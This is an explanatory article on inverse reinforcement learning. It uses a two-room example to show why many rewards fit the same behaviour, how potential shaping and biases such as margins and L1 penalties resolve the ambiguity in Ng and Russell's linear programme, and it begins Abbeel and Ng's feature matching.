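# Why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs a bias, and how early methods restricted the search for a reward

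## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The answer is a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem under its present name in 1998. Researchers have since used IRL to make helicopters perform aerobatics, to predict the routes of taxi drivers and to model how pedestrians avoid one another.

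Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them. IRL methods therefore differ largely in what they add to the data to settle on an answer. The best-known addition is the principle of maximum entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought into the field in 2008. It selects one distribution over behaviour but not one reward, so choosing a reward still requires a restricted class of candidates, a convention, a prior or further data.

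### The model and the problem

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires a model of how goals produce behaviour, and most IRL methods use the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists all three forms, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

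A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted total of the rewards that it collects from there:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

A building with two rooms shows most of the difficulties. From either room, action a leads to room 2 and action b leads to room 1. The agent starts in room 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward depends only on the room, so two numbers, R1 and R2, describe it completely. At each step the agent collects the reward of the room it is in and then moves. An agent that always takes a collects R1 once and R2 at every later step, for a discounted total of R1 + R2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = R1 + R2. An agent that always takes b stays in room 1 and collects a discounted total of 2 × R1.

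In the inverse problem, the observer knows the rooms, the actions, where each action leads and the discount factor, but not the rewards. The observer also has either the agent's policy or recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The observed agent is by custom called the "expert", even if it is not especially skilled. The task is to find a reward that best explains the expert's behaviour. Russell (1998) put this problem to the machine-learning community in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Rudolf Kalman had posed a version of it in control theory in 1964, when he asked which functions a given control law optimises for a given dynamical system. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) counts this "inverse problem of optimal control" as the first formulation of IRL.

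### Why infer the reward and not only the policy

Someone who only wants to copy the expert can skip the reward and fit a policy directly to the recorded actions. This method, behaviour cloning, may be enough when circumstances stay the same.

A cloned policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the expert in the two-room building always takes a, and an electrician then swaps the wiring so that a leads to room 1 and b to room 2. A cloned policy still takes a and stays in room 1, whereas an observer who had inferred that the expert likes room 2 would switch to b. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. If the new environment has extra states, the observer may only need to extend the reward to them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement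 Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still justifies IRL by contrasting a cloned policy, tied to the dynamics it came from, with a reward that can "in principle" transfer.

A second use of IRL is predicting what others will do. A car merging onto a motorway does better if it can anticipate the actions of a driver already in the lane, including in traffic that neither has met before. Scientists may also want the reward for its own sake. Russell suggested IRL as a source of computational models of human and animal behaviour, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. IRL can also help when a designer knows roughly what matters in a task but not how much each thing matters. In the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe, the learner used recorded flights to recover an expert operator's preferences over 24 features, which few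 people would want to weight by hand.

All of these uses require a reward that is correct in situations where the observer did not see the expert act. This is a stricter requirement than fitting the demonstrations, and some of the ambiguities of IRL interfere with it more than others.

### Half the plane of rewards fits

The perfect expert always chooses a, which is optimal exactly when R2 ≥ R1. The expert starts in room 1 and collects R1 at the first step whatever it does. After that, each action only determines the next room, because both actions are available in both rooms and lead to the same places from each. An optimal agent therefore picks the room with the larger reward every time.

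This condition holds on half of the plane of possible rewards (R1, R2). The pairs (0, 1), (0, 1000), (−8, −7) and (3, 3) all satisfy it. All the pairs that satisfy it make up the feasible reward set, which is the set of reward functions under which the assumed model of the expert predicts the observed behaviour. In larger MDPs the single inequality becomes a system of inequalities, which Ng and Russell wrote in matrix form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A longer recording of the perfect expert would not shrink this set, because the observer already knows the entire policy.

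### Where the ambiguity comes from

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Any other constant reward, such as (3, 3), does the same. Because these rewards fit all behaviour equally well, they don't explain the expert's.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the order of the policies unchanged. In the two-room building, adding c to both R1 and R2 raises the value of every policy by 2c. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales the differences between the policies' values without reversing any. A recitation sheet from MIT (2022) refers to a way of rescaling an MDP's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy. With two rooms and rewards that depend only on the room, every pair with R2 > R1 is the pair (0, 1) multiplied by R2 − R1 and shifted by R1. The only other pairs that fit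 are the constant ones on the edge of the half-plane.

Once the reward may depend on the move as well as the room, there is a subtler source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for every move the term

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

This is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policy for any choice of potential. They were concerned with training, where designers add rewards to guide a learner and want to avoid changing the task by accident. The theorem also limits what an observer can infer, since behaviour cannot reveal a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same.

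The proof takes a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms, each with its discount, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded. The discounted return of every path from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀). The value of every policy from state s falls from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so a policy that was best before the change is still best after it.

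We can apply this to the two rooms with the reward R = (0, 1) and the potential Φ = (0, 4), which is 0 for room 1 and 4 for room 2.

| Move | Reward before shaping | Added term | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 (action b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 1 to room 2 (action a) | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Stay in room 2 (action a) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Room 2 to room 1 (action b) | 1 | −4 | −3 |

The shaped reward in the last column leads to the same behaviour as the original, although the two appear to describe different preferences. Taken at face value, the original describes someone who likes being in room 2, while the shaped reward describes someone who enjoys arriving there, dislikes staying, and dislikes leaving even more. Under the shaped reward, always taking a from room 1 earns 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 1, the same total as before, because the potential of room 1 is 0. From room 2 it earns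 −2 instead of 2, a drop of 4. In either room, taking b once and then returning to a lowers the total by 0.5 under both rewards.

Adding a constant is a special case. With γ = 0.5, giving both rooms the potential −2c adds c to every reward.

Keeping the bonus of 2 for entering room 2 but dropping the charges in the table changes the optimal policy. An agent who enters room 2 and stays now earns 2 + 1 = 3 from the start. An agent who shuttles between the rooms earns 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 + …, about 3.33, because it collects the bonus repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, leaving discounting aside, the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-made training rewards to additions that break this rule.

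They also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, potential shaping is the only safe change apart from positive scaling. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, the proof does assume something about the transition dynamics, and Porteus had already published related transformations in operations research in 1975.

An observer in IRL usually knows the MDP, which increases the ambiguity, because an alternative reward only has to preserve the behaviour in that one environment. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of such alternatives for an optimal expert. Each one comes from choosing an arbitrary new value for every state, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that they attain exactly these values, and letting every other action fall short by any amount. In the table above, the −3 for leaving room 2 could just as well be −300, because the expert never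 leaves room 2, and this only implies that the reward for leaving is at most −2.5.

Rewards are also ambiguous in places the expert never visits. If we add a third room, and a third action c that leads there from anywhere, the expert's behaviour only partly limits that room's reward. When rewards depend only on the room and R = (0, 1) for the first two, always taking a remains optimal as long as R3 is at most 1, so the third room could be nearly as good as room 2 or far worse. When rewards may also depend on moves, there is no upper limit. Staying in room 3 could give a reward of 100 at every step, and the expert would still stay out if the move into the room had a net reward of −99 or less. A room that no sequence of actions reaches can have any reward.

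*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sorts these cases a little differently, into constant rewards, arithmetic operations such as rescaling, and behaviour that fails to distinguish between two rewards that both explain it. The last category is by far the largest. The ambiguity remains even when the expert is imperfect. For an expert whose choices are soft-optimal, meaning that better actions are more probable but not certain, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again finds potential shaping and changes to the reward where the expert never goes.

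### When the ambiguity does harm

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the same building, there is no need to choose among (0, 1), (0, 1000) and the shaped reward, because all three give "always take a". Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Two rewards are equivalent for a data source if they would produce the same data, and equivalent for an application if they would produce the same output. The ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that are equivalent for the data source are also equivalent for the application.

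The constant rewards fail the test even in the original building. An algorithm that chooses (3, 3) fits the perfect expert's behaviour, but can then return "always take b" as an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. An expert who never takes b must then regard b as strictly worse, so the rewards on the edge of the half-plane are ruled out. The assumption is plausible for many experts, but the observer can't see whether it holds. For example, a person may always take the same one of two equally good routes to work.

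Harmless ambiguity also makes it hard to measure how accurate an inferred reward is. The rewards (0, 1) and (0, 1000) are numerically far apart but lead to the same behaviour, while (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) are very close but lead to opposite behaviour. Arora and Doshi conclude that one should instead compare the values, under the true reward, of the expert's policy and the policy computed from the inferred reward. Under (0, 1), the values of "always a" and "always b" differ by 1 from either room. This measure requires the true reward, so it can only be used in tests where the experimenter chose the reward.

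Much of the harmless ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose that, before the electrician swaps the wiring, the observer has inferred the shaped reward and stored it by room and action: in room 1, a gives 2 and b gives 0; in room 2, a gives −1 and b gives −3. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly under the old wiring. After the swap, taking a in room 1 keeps the agent there and, according to the table, gives 2 at every step, or 4 in total, so the agent stays. Under the true reward (0, 1), it earns nothing by staying, when it could have earned 1 by taking b.

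The planner fails after the swap because the observer recorded the reward of 2 for moving to room 2 as a reward for taking action a, which assumes that a still leads there. Shaping alone would not have caused this. If the observer had stored the same numbers by the room left and the room entered, the planner would still have gone to room 2, because the 1999 theorem holds for any transition probabilities. Villin and colleagues describe the general situation for rewards on states and actions, where demonstrations in a single MDP leave part of the reward undetermined, and which part depends on that MDP. A change in the discount factor can also mislead the planner, even when the observer stores the reward by rooms. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward gives entering room 2 and staying there a value of 2 − 9 = −7 from the start, which is lower than the value of staying in room 1.

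Adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it can also matter when the problem changes. The rewards (0, 1) and (−2, −1) differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour in the original building. If we add an exit that ends the process after the current step, it is best to go to room 2 and stay under (0, 1), but to leave at once under (−2, −1). Skalse and colleagues rule out the constant shift by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the process ends. Scale matters when the inferred reward is combined with a penalty in fixed units. If moving to room 2 incurs a penalty of 3, the move is not worthwhile under (0, 1), where the room yields 1 in total, but it is under (0, 10).

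Rewards that depend on the next state raise a more serious problem. In the original building, taking action a in room 1 never leaves the agent in room 1, so the reward for that event could be anything, say −100. If the door now sticks one time in ten, the inferred reward adds an average penalty of 10 to each attempt to leave room 1. A planner that uses this reward stops trying to leave, although leaving is as good an idea as before under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. For any choice of expected rewards in the states and actions where the probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and produces exactly those expected rewards. An observer can avoid this problem by excluding rewards that depend on the next state. This seems to me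 a strong reason to exclude them, but it comes from the intended use of the reward and not from the demonstrations.

More varied data helps too. An observer who sees the expert switch to b after the rewiring can rule out the table that made a in room 1 look attractive. Villin and colleagues report that, for soft-optimal experts, earlier work had shown demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics to be enough. They introduce a method for choosing which dynamics to show the expert next. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. An observer can't always change the dynamics, for example when studying recorded taxi routes.

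### Ill-posed problems and bias

Arora and Doshi call the search for the reward that best explains behaviour "essentially ill-posed". The term goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who considered a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution varies gradually with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. IRL chiefly fails the second, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

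The problem can also have no solution, or solutions that change abruptly when the behaviour changes slightly. If the observer assumes a perfectly optimal expert and allows the zero reward, a solution always exists. If the observer excludes constant rewards, there may be none. For example, no pair with R1 ≠ R2 explains an expert who moves back and forth between the two rooms for ever. If the expert takes action a with probability 0.999 instead of 1, the feasible reward set shrinks from half the plane to the line R1 = R2, because a perfect optimiser mixes two actions only if they are equally good. The noisy expert of the two-room example, who takes action a 90% of the time, gives the same line. This would mean that the expert does not care which room it is in and favours a for no reason. That is hard to believe, which is a large part of the motivation for models in which the expert makes mistakes.

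To get one answer from an ill-posed problem, a method must favour some solutions over others for reasons that don't come from the data. In IRL, a bias is anything besides fit to the behaviour that favours some rewards over others: a restricted class of rewards, a bound on their size, a required margin between the expert and the alternatives, a prior probability, or a convention. The term is not a criticism and is unrelated to human cognitive biases. Scobee and Sastry describe much of the work in the field as imposing additional structure to make the problem well-posed. A bias can be good or bad for a given purpose, and readers can judge a method's bias only if its description states the bias openly.

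The two-room example already restricts the reward by letting it depend only on the room. The building allows four moves, so a reward on moves would have four numbers to infer. The restriction cuts this to two and excludes the shaped reward in the table, which gives 0 for staying in room 1 and 2 for leaving it. Shifting the remaining rewards by a constant or scaling them by a positive number still fits the same behaviour. An observer can remove this freedom by convention, setting R1 to 0 and the size of the difference between the rooms to 1, which leaves only the reward (0, 1). The expert's behaviour supplied only the sign of R2 − R1, and it can do so only if the expert is not indifferent between the rooms.

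## Ng and Russell's linear programme

With two rooms, an observer can settle on one reward by setting R1 to 0 and the difference between the rooms to 1. A larger MDP needs a rule that works for any number of states. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed one in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out exactly which rewards make the expert's policy optimal, then turned the choice among those rewards into a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of inequalities.

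### The condition for an optimal expert

Suppose an MDP has N states and the expert takes the same action, a₁, in all of them. This loses no generality, because the observer can relabel the actions in each state so that a₁ stands for whatever the expert does there. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R of N numbers. Each action has an N × N transition matrix, in which each row gives the probabilities of the next states from one current state. Let P₁ be the matrix for a₁ and Pⱼ the matrix for another action aⱼ.

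The expert's values V satisfy the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so each entry is the expected discounted number of visits the expert makes to a given state from a given starting state.

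The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. That is, taking aj once and then going back to a1 must never be worth more than taking a1 throughout. The agent collects the reward of the current state in either case, so this reward drops out of the comparison, and so does the common factor γ. This leaves P₁V ≥ PⱼV, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

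(P₁ − Pⱼ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action aj,

with one inequality for each state. From right to left, R lists the rewards, the inverse converts them into long-run values under the expert's policy, and P₁ − Pⱼ compares the average value of the next state after a1 with the average after aj.

In the two-room building, a1 is action a and the only other action is b. Both rows of the matrix for a are (0, 1), and both rows of the matrix for b are (1, 0). With γ = 0.5, the inverse has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the expert's values are R1 + R2 from room 1 and 2 × R2 from room 2. The second value minus the first is R2 − R1, and the constraint for each room requires this difference to be at least 0, which gives the half-plane from the previous section.

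### A cone of solutions

Each inequality restricts the reward to a half-space whose boundary passes through zero. The feasible reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex cone. The sum of two feasible rewards is therefore feasible, as is any non-negative multiple of one, so zero is always feasible. Juneja (2020), in a review of the paper, notes that every constant reward is feasible too. The rows of P₁ and Pⱼ all sum to 1, so a constant cancels when one matrix is subtracted from the other.

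Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to sort IRL problems into three kinds. In the best kind, some reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative. In the second, non-zero rewards fit, but each leaves the expert's policy tied with some alternative. In the third, no non-zero reward fits. This third kind can't occur with state-only rewards, because non-zero constant rewards always fit. At worst, only constant rewards fit, as with the expert who moves back and forth between the two rooms forever.

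Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one would exclude the constant rewards. According to Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell considered this requirement and found it too weak, because it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-room building, (0, 0.000001) would satisfy it.

### The full programme

Ng and Russell instead kept the inequalities as they were and added an objective:

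maximise Σᵢ minⱼ [(P₁(i) − Pⱼ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P₁ − Pⱼ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action aj, and |Rᵢ| ≤ Rmax for every state i.

P₁(i) is row i of P₁, and ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The observer chooses λ ≥ 0 and Rmax > 0.

The sum over states adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the second-best action, so it acts as a margin. It favours rewards under which the expert's action is clearly better than the alternatives. It weights every state equally, including states the expert would never reach from the actual starting point.

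The L1 term penalises large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that it encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, much as regularisation keeps a statistical model simple. Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify the term on the grounds that small rewards are "more natural". The term also treats zero as the default reward, so it distinguishes between rewards that differ only by a constant. For example, (0, 1) has a norm of 1 and (5, 6) has a norm of 11.

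The bound Rmax sets the scale of the reward. Without it, doubling R would double both the gaps and the penalty, so the objective would either never rise above zero or grow without limit. Ng and Russell also introduced a bias before any optimisation by requiring the reward to depend only on the state.

Juneja asks how this can be a linear programme when it maximises a minimum, which is not a linear function. The usual solution is to add a variable for each state, require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximise it in place of the minimum. A similar change handles the absolute values in the penalty. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrite the programme this way so that users can type it into an off-the-shelf solver. Their version has 2mk inequalities for m states and k actions, or eight for the two-room building.

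### The two rooms with Rmax = 1

For the perfect expert, the gap is R2 − R1 in both rooms, so the objective is

2(R2 − R1) − λ(|R1| + |R2|).

Raising R2 from zero adds 2 per unit to the objective, and the penalty subtracts λ per unit. Lowering R1 from zero has the same effect. If λ is less than 2, both changes increase the objective until they reach the bound, so the programme returns (−1, 1). If λ is more than 2, neither change increases it, and the programme returns (0, 0).

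The programme therefore never returns a true reward of (0, 1), except by accident when λ is exactly 2. At that value, every pair with R1 between −1 and 0 and R2 between 0 and 1 ties for first place, and a solver might return any of them. An expert whose true reward is (0.9, 1) barely prefers room 2 but also always takes a, so the programme again returns (−1, 1), because Rmax alone sets the size of the preference in the answer.

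This does no harm for planning in the same building, since (−1, 1) is (0, 1) doubled and shifted down by 1. The shift matters again once the building has an exit. If room 2 is locked, an agent in room 1 should leave at once under (−1, 1), but has no reason to under (0, 1). R1 comes out negative because lowering it widens the gap just as well as raising R2 does, even though the expert gave no sign of disliking room 1 in itself.

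Zhu and colleagues mention that an observer who knows the rewards are non-negative can replace the lower bound −Rmax with 0. With this change, the two-room programme returns exactly (0, 1) for any λ below 2. The expert's behaviour is the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing that the rewards are non-negative.

The restriction to state-only rewards matters even more. Vaidyanath says that Ng and Russell made it to simplify the mathematics and that extending the method to actions is simple. The extension is algebraically simple, but it gives a worse answer. With a separate reward for each action in each room and a small positive λ, maximising the summed gap gives 1 for taking a in room 2, 0 for taking a in room 1, and −1 for taking b in either room. This reward mostly penalises the agent for not doing what the expert did. If the electrician now swaps the wiring, so that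 b leads to room 2, an agent in room 1 would have to take the penalised action to get there. Taking b and then a is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent keeps taking a and stays in room 1, as a cloned policy would.

### Choosing λ

Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell expected a "phase transition" at some value λ₀, with the best reward staying well away from zero when λ is below λ₀ and equal to zero when λ is above it. They recommended a λ just under λ₀, which should give the simplest reward that still explains something.

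Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists and show how to calculate it. When the summed gap is linear in the rewards, the threshold is the maximum rate at which changing any single reward increases the gap. If the second-best action changes with the reward, the slope at zero is ambiguous, and the formula uses the admissible slope that gives the smallest maximum rate. In the two-room building, the slopes are −2 for R1 and 2 for R2, so λ₀ = 2, which agrees with the direct calculation.

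The recommendation to stay just under the threshold relies on less useful rewards dropping to zero before more useful ones as λ rises. In the two-room building both rewards are equally useful, so they drop to zero together. At λ = 1.99 the solution is still (−1, 1), and the penalty never produces a solution with only one non-zero reward.

Adding the third room and the action c that leads there from anywhere changes this. The expert still always takes a, and the gap in each of the three rooms is R2 minus the larger of R1 and R3. Starting from zero reward, raising R2 by one unit adds 3 to the summed gap and λ to the penalty. Lowering R1 and R3 by one unit each also adds 3 to the summed gap, but it adds 2λ to the penalty, and the gap doesn't grow unless both fall. The programme therefore returns (−1, 1, −1) for λ below 1.5, (0, 1, 0) for λ between 1.5 and 3, and zero above 3. Here the advice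 works as intended, since a λ just under 3 gives a single rewarded room.

The sparse answer is correct if the true reward is sparse. But an expert with the reward (0, 1, 0.9) would behave the same way, and the programme would still return (0, 1, 0). An observer who relied on it would conclude that room 3 was no better than room 1.

Zhu and colleagues say that setting λ equal to the threshold yields the "simplest" reward, but that in practice people more often search for a value slightly below it. The two-room example supports choosing a value below the threshold, because at exactly λ = 2 the zero reward is one of the tied answers.

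### Linear features and sampled trajectories

Listing a reward for every state is impossible when the states form a continuum, such as the positions and speeds of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

The observer chooses the features φ, and the programme finds their weights α, each between −1 and 1. The expert's value function is the sum, with the same weights, of the values the expert would have if each feature alone were the reward. All the comparisons between actions therefore stay linear in the weights, so a linear programme can still find the weights.

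Two things have to change. There are now infinitely many states to check, so the algorithm checks a finite sample. And the features may be too crude to express any useful reward under which the expert is optimal, so Ng and Russell stopped insisting on the inequalities. They passed each gap x through a function p that leaves it alone when it is positive and doubles it when it is negative:

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0.

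If the expert's action falls short of an alternative by 1 in one state, this cancels gaps totalling 2 in other states. The solution can still include a violation if it widens the gaps in other states enough, so the expert's policy need not be optimal under the reward the programme returns. The factor of 2 is another of Ng and Russell's design choices. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead measures each violation with its own variable and lets the user set the penalty.

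The choice of features can also determine the reward when the penalty and the bound do not. If the only feature in the two-room building is 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1, the programme returns (0, 1). If the only feature is 1 in both rooms, the programme can only give both rooms the same reward, so it learns nothing about which room the agent prefers.

The third algorithm needs recorded trajectories from a fixed starting state, a simulator, and a way of finding the best policy for any given reward. It doesn't need the expert's full policy or the transition probabilities. It estimates how much of each feature the expert collects, and does the same for a randomly chosen policy. A linear programme then finds the weights that maximise the expert's lead over this policy, with any deficit again counted double. The algorithm computes the best policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the list of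 policies compared with the expert's, and solves the programme again. It repeats these steps until the observer is satisfied. Abbeel and Ng later kept this loop but replaced the linear programme with a quadratic one.

Because of the doubled penalty, this version also works for the noisy expert, who takes a only 90% of the time. With one feature for each room, the noisy expert's discounted total from room 1 is 1.1 × R1 + 0.9 × R2. Suppose the first policy on the list is "always b", which is worth 2 × R1. The expert leads by 0.9(R2 − R1), so the programme returns (−1, 1). The best policy for this reward is "always a", which is worth R1 + R2 and beats the expert by 0.1(R2 − R1). The second round doubles this deficit to 0.2(R2 − R1) and subtracts it from the expert's lead over "always b". The net lead is 0.7(R2 − R1), so the programme returns (−1, 1) again. "Always a" is still the best policy,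 so there is no new policy to add to the list.

This is a clear improvement on the exact condition, under which an expert who mixes the two actions must be indifferent between the rooms. But the 10% of choices that went the other way do not affect the reward, which is the same as for the perfect expert. An observer who used it to predict the noisy expert would predict action a every time.

### Experiments

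Ng and Russell tried the algorithms on three small simulated problems. Shaz-5 restates the settings in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* in order to replicate them. The first problem is a 5 × 5 grid on which the agent travels from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, where the process ends. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The first algorithm received the policy and the transition probabilities and had to recover the reward. The Gradient reproduces the paper's figures for this kind of problem, which show a true reward that is non-zero in only one square and an estimate that becomes simpler as λ increases.

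The second problem is the "mountain car", a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Ng and Russell used the version of their linear programme for linear features, with 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position alone. They divided positions and velocities into a 120 × 120 grid to compute the policy and evaluated the objective at 5,000 states.

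The third problem is a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1, where each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Ng and Russell tested the trajectory algorithm on this problem, again with bell-shaped features.

Shaz-5's replication found a reward that "closely approximated" the true one on the small grid, one that captured the structure of the true reward for the car, and "reasonable solutions" on the continuous square. It described these results without error measures. The problems also suited the method. On the small grid, the true reward is non-zero in only one square, the kind of reward the L1 penalty helps to find. In the other two problems, both the true reward and the features depend only on position. The tests show that the algorithms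 give sensible answers when the true reward is simple, but they can't show how often true rewards are simple.

Zhu and colleagues report results for a larger case, a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and Rmax = 100, their solver took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85; it is 1 for rewards that differ only in scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states.

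Both figures are hard to interpret. The rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 1) lead to identical behaviour in the two-room building, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71. The constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so a mismatch in 6% of states presumably means that other actions tie with the expert's there. The constraints allow ties, and the objective favours a large total gap without requiring a gap in every state.

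### How far the heuristics go

In their abstract, Ng and Russell call the criteria "natural heuristics" that attempt to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. According to The Gradient, they also allowed that other heuristics might be useful. "Heuristics" is a fair description, because the margin, the penalty and the bound are preferences, unlike the optimality condition, which is a theorem. The paper presents them only as preferences.

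"Natural" is more debatable, because there is no general reason why an expert's true reward should make every choice as clear-cut as possible. People often choose between options that are nearly equally good. If someone takes the slightly faster of two routes every day, the programme would favour a reward that makes the slower one much worse. The margin is easier to defend if the aim is to compute a policy, because a large margin makes small errors in the transition probabilities less likely to change which action is best.

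Komanduru and Honorio build on this advantage. They describe Ng and Russell's criteria as chosen to give a unique solution, and propose a different programme that minimises the reward's L1 norm while requiring a gap of at least 1 for every alternative action in every state. They prove that when the observer estimates the transition probabilities from samples, on the order of n² log(nk) samples, for n states and k actions, are enough to ensure with high probability that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward and the true probabilities. The proof assumes that some reward makes the expert's policy strictly best, and the required number of samples grows as that reward's margin shrinks. In their experiments, they report, the method did better than the original programme at recovering rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

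The guarantee applies to the policy but does not determine a unique reward. In the two-room building, Ng and Russell's programme minimises |R1| + |R2| subject to R2 − R1 ≥ 1. Every reward on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) is a solution, including (−0.5, 0.5).

Ng and Russell's preferences can also be interpreted probabilistically. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites work showing that their method, like most others that don't use probabilities explicitly, amounts to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior and measure of fit. The L1 penalty then corresponds to a prior belief that rewards near zero are more likely. The belief is easier to dispute when stated this way, though it is no more accurate.

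Ng and Russell recognised that they had left several problems open. According to Vaidyanath, these include handling noise in the expert's observations and actions, finding rewards that are easy to learn from as well as simple, and explaining experts whose behaviour makes sense only within parts of the state space. Zhu and colleagues address a version of the last problem. They tested an agent on a 48 × 48 grid, chasing a target that jumps to a new square each time the agent reaches it, so no single reward on squares explains the whole recording. They split the 2,022 recorded actions at the jumps and applied the inequalities only to the squares visited in each segment. The highest estimated reward fell on the correct square every time. However, they had given the algorithm the times of the jumps, which an observer would first have to estimate in real recordings.

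Newer linear programmes also have to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) estimates the whole feasible set from recorded data, but still has to avoid the degenerate rewards in it. It does this by adding some trajectories from a worse policy and maximising the expert's lead over that policy. A few such trajectories were enough in the experiments, but someone has to know beforehand that they are worse.

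## Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature expectations

Ng and Russell's third algorithm compared the expert with a growing list of other policies and returned a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used a growing list of policies, but to find a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. Their algorithm may never recover that reward.

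Abbeel and Ng's motivating example is driving, where speed, following distance, lane choice and pedestrian safety all matter. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight each one should get, so their method requires the observer to supply only the list of features.

### Why matching is enough

Like Ng and Russell's second algorithm, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature is between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

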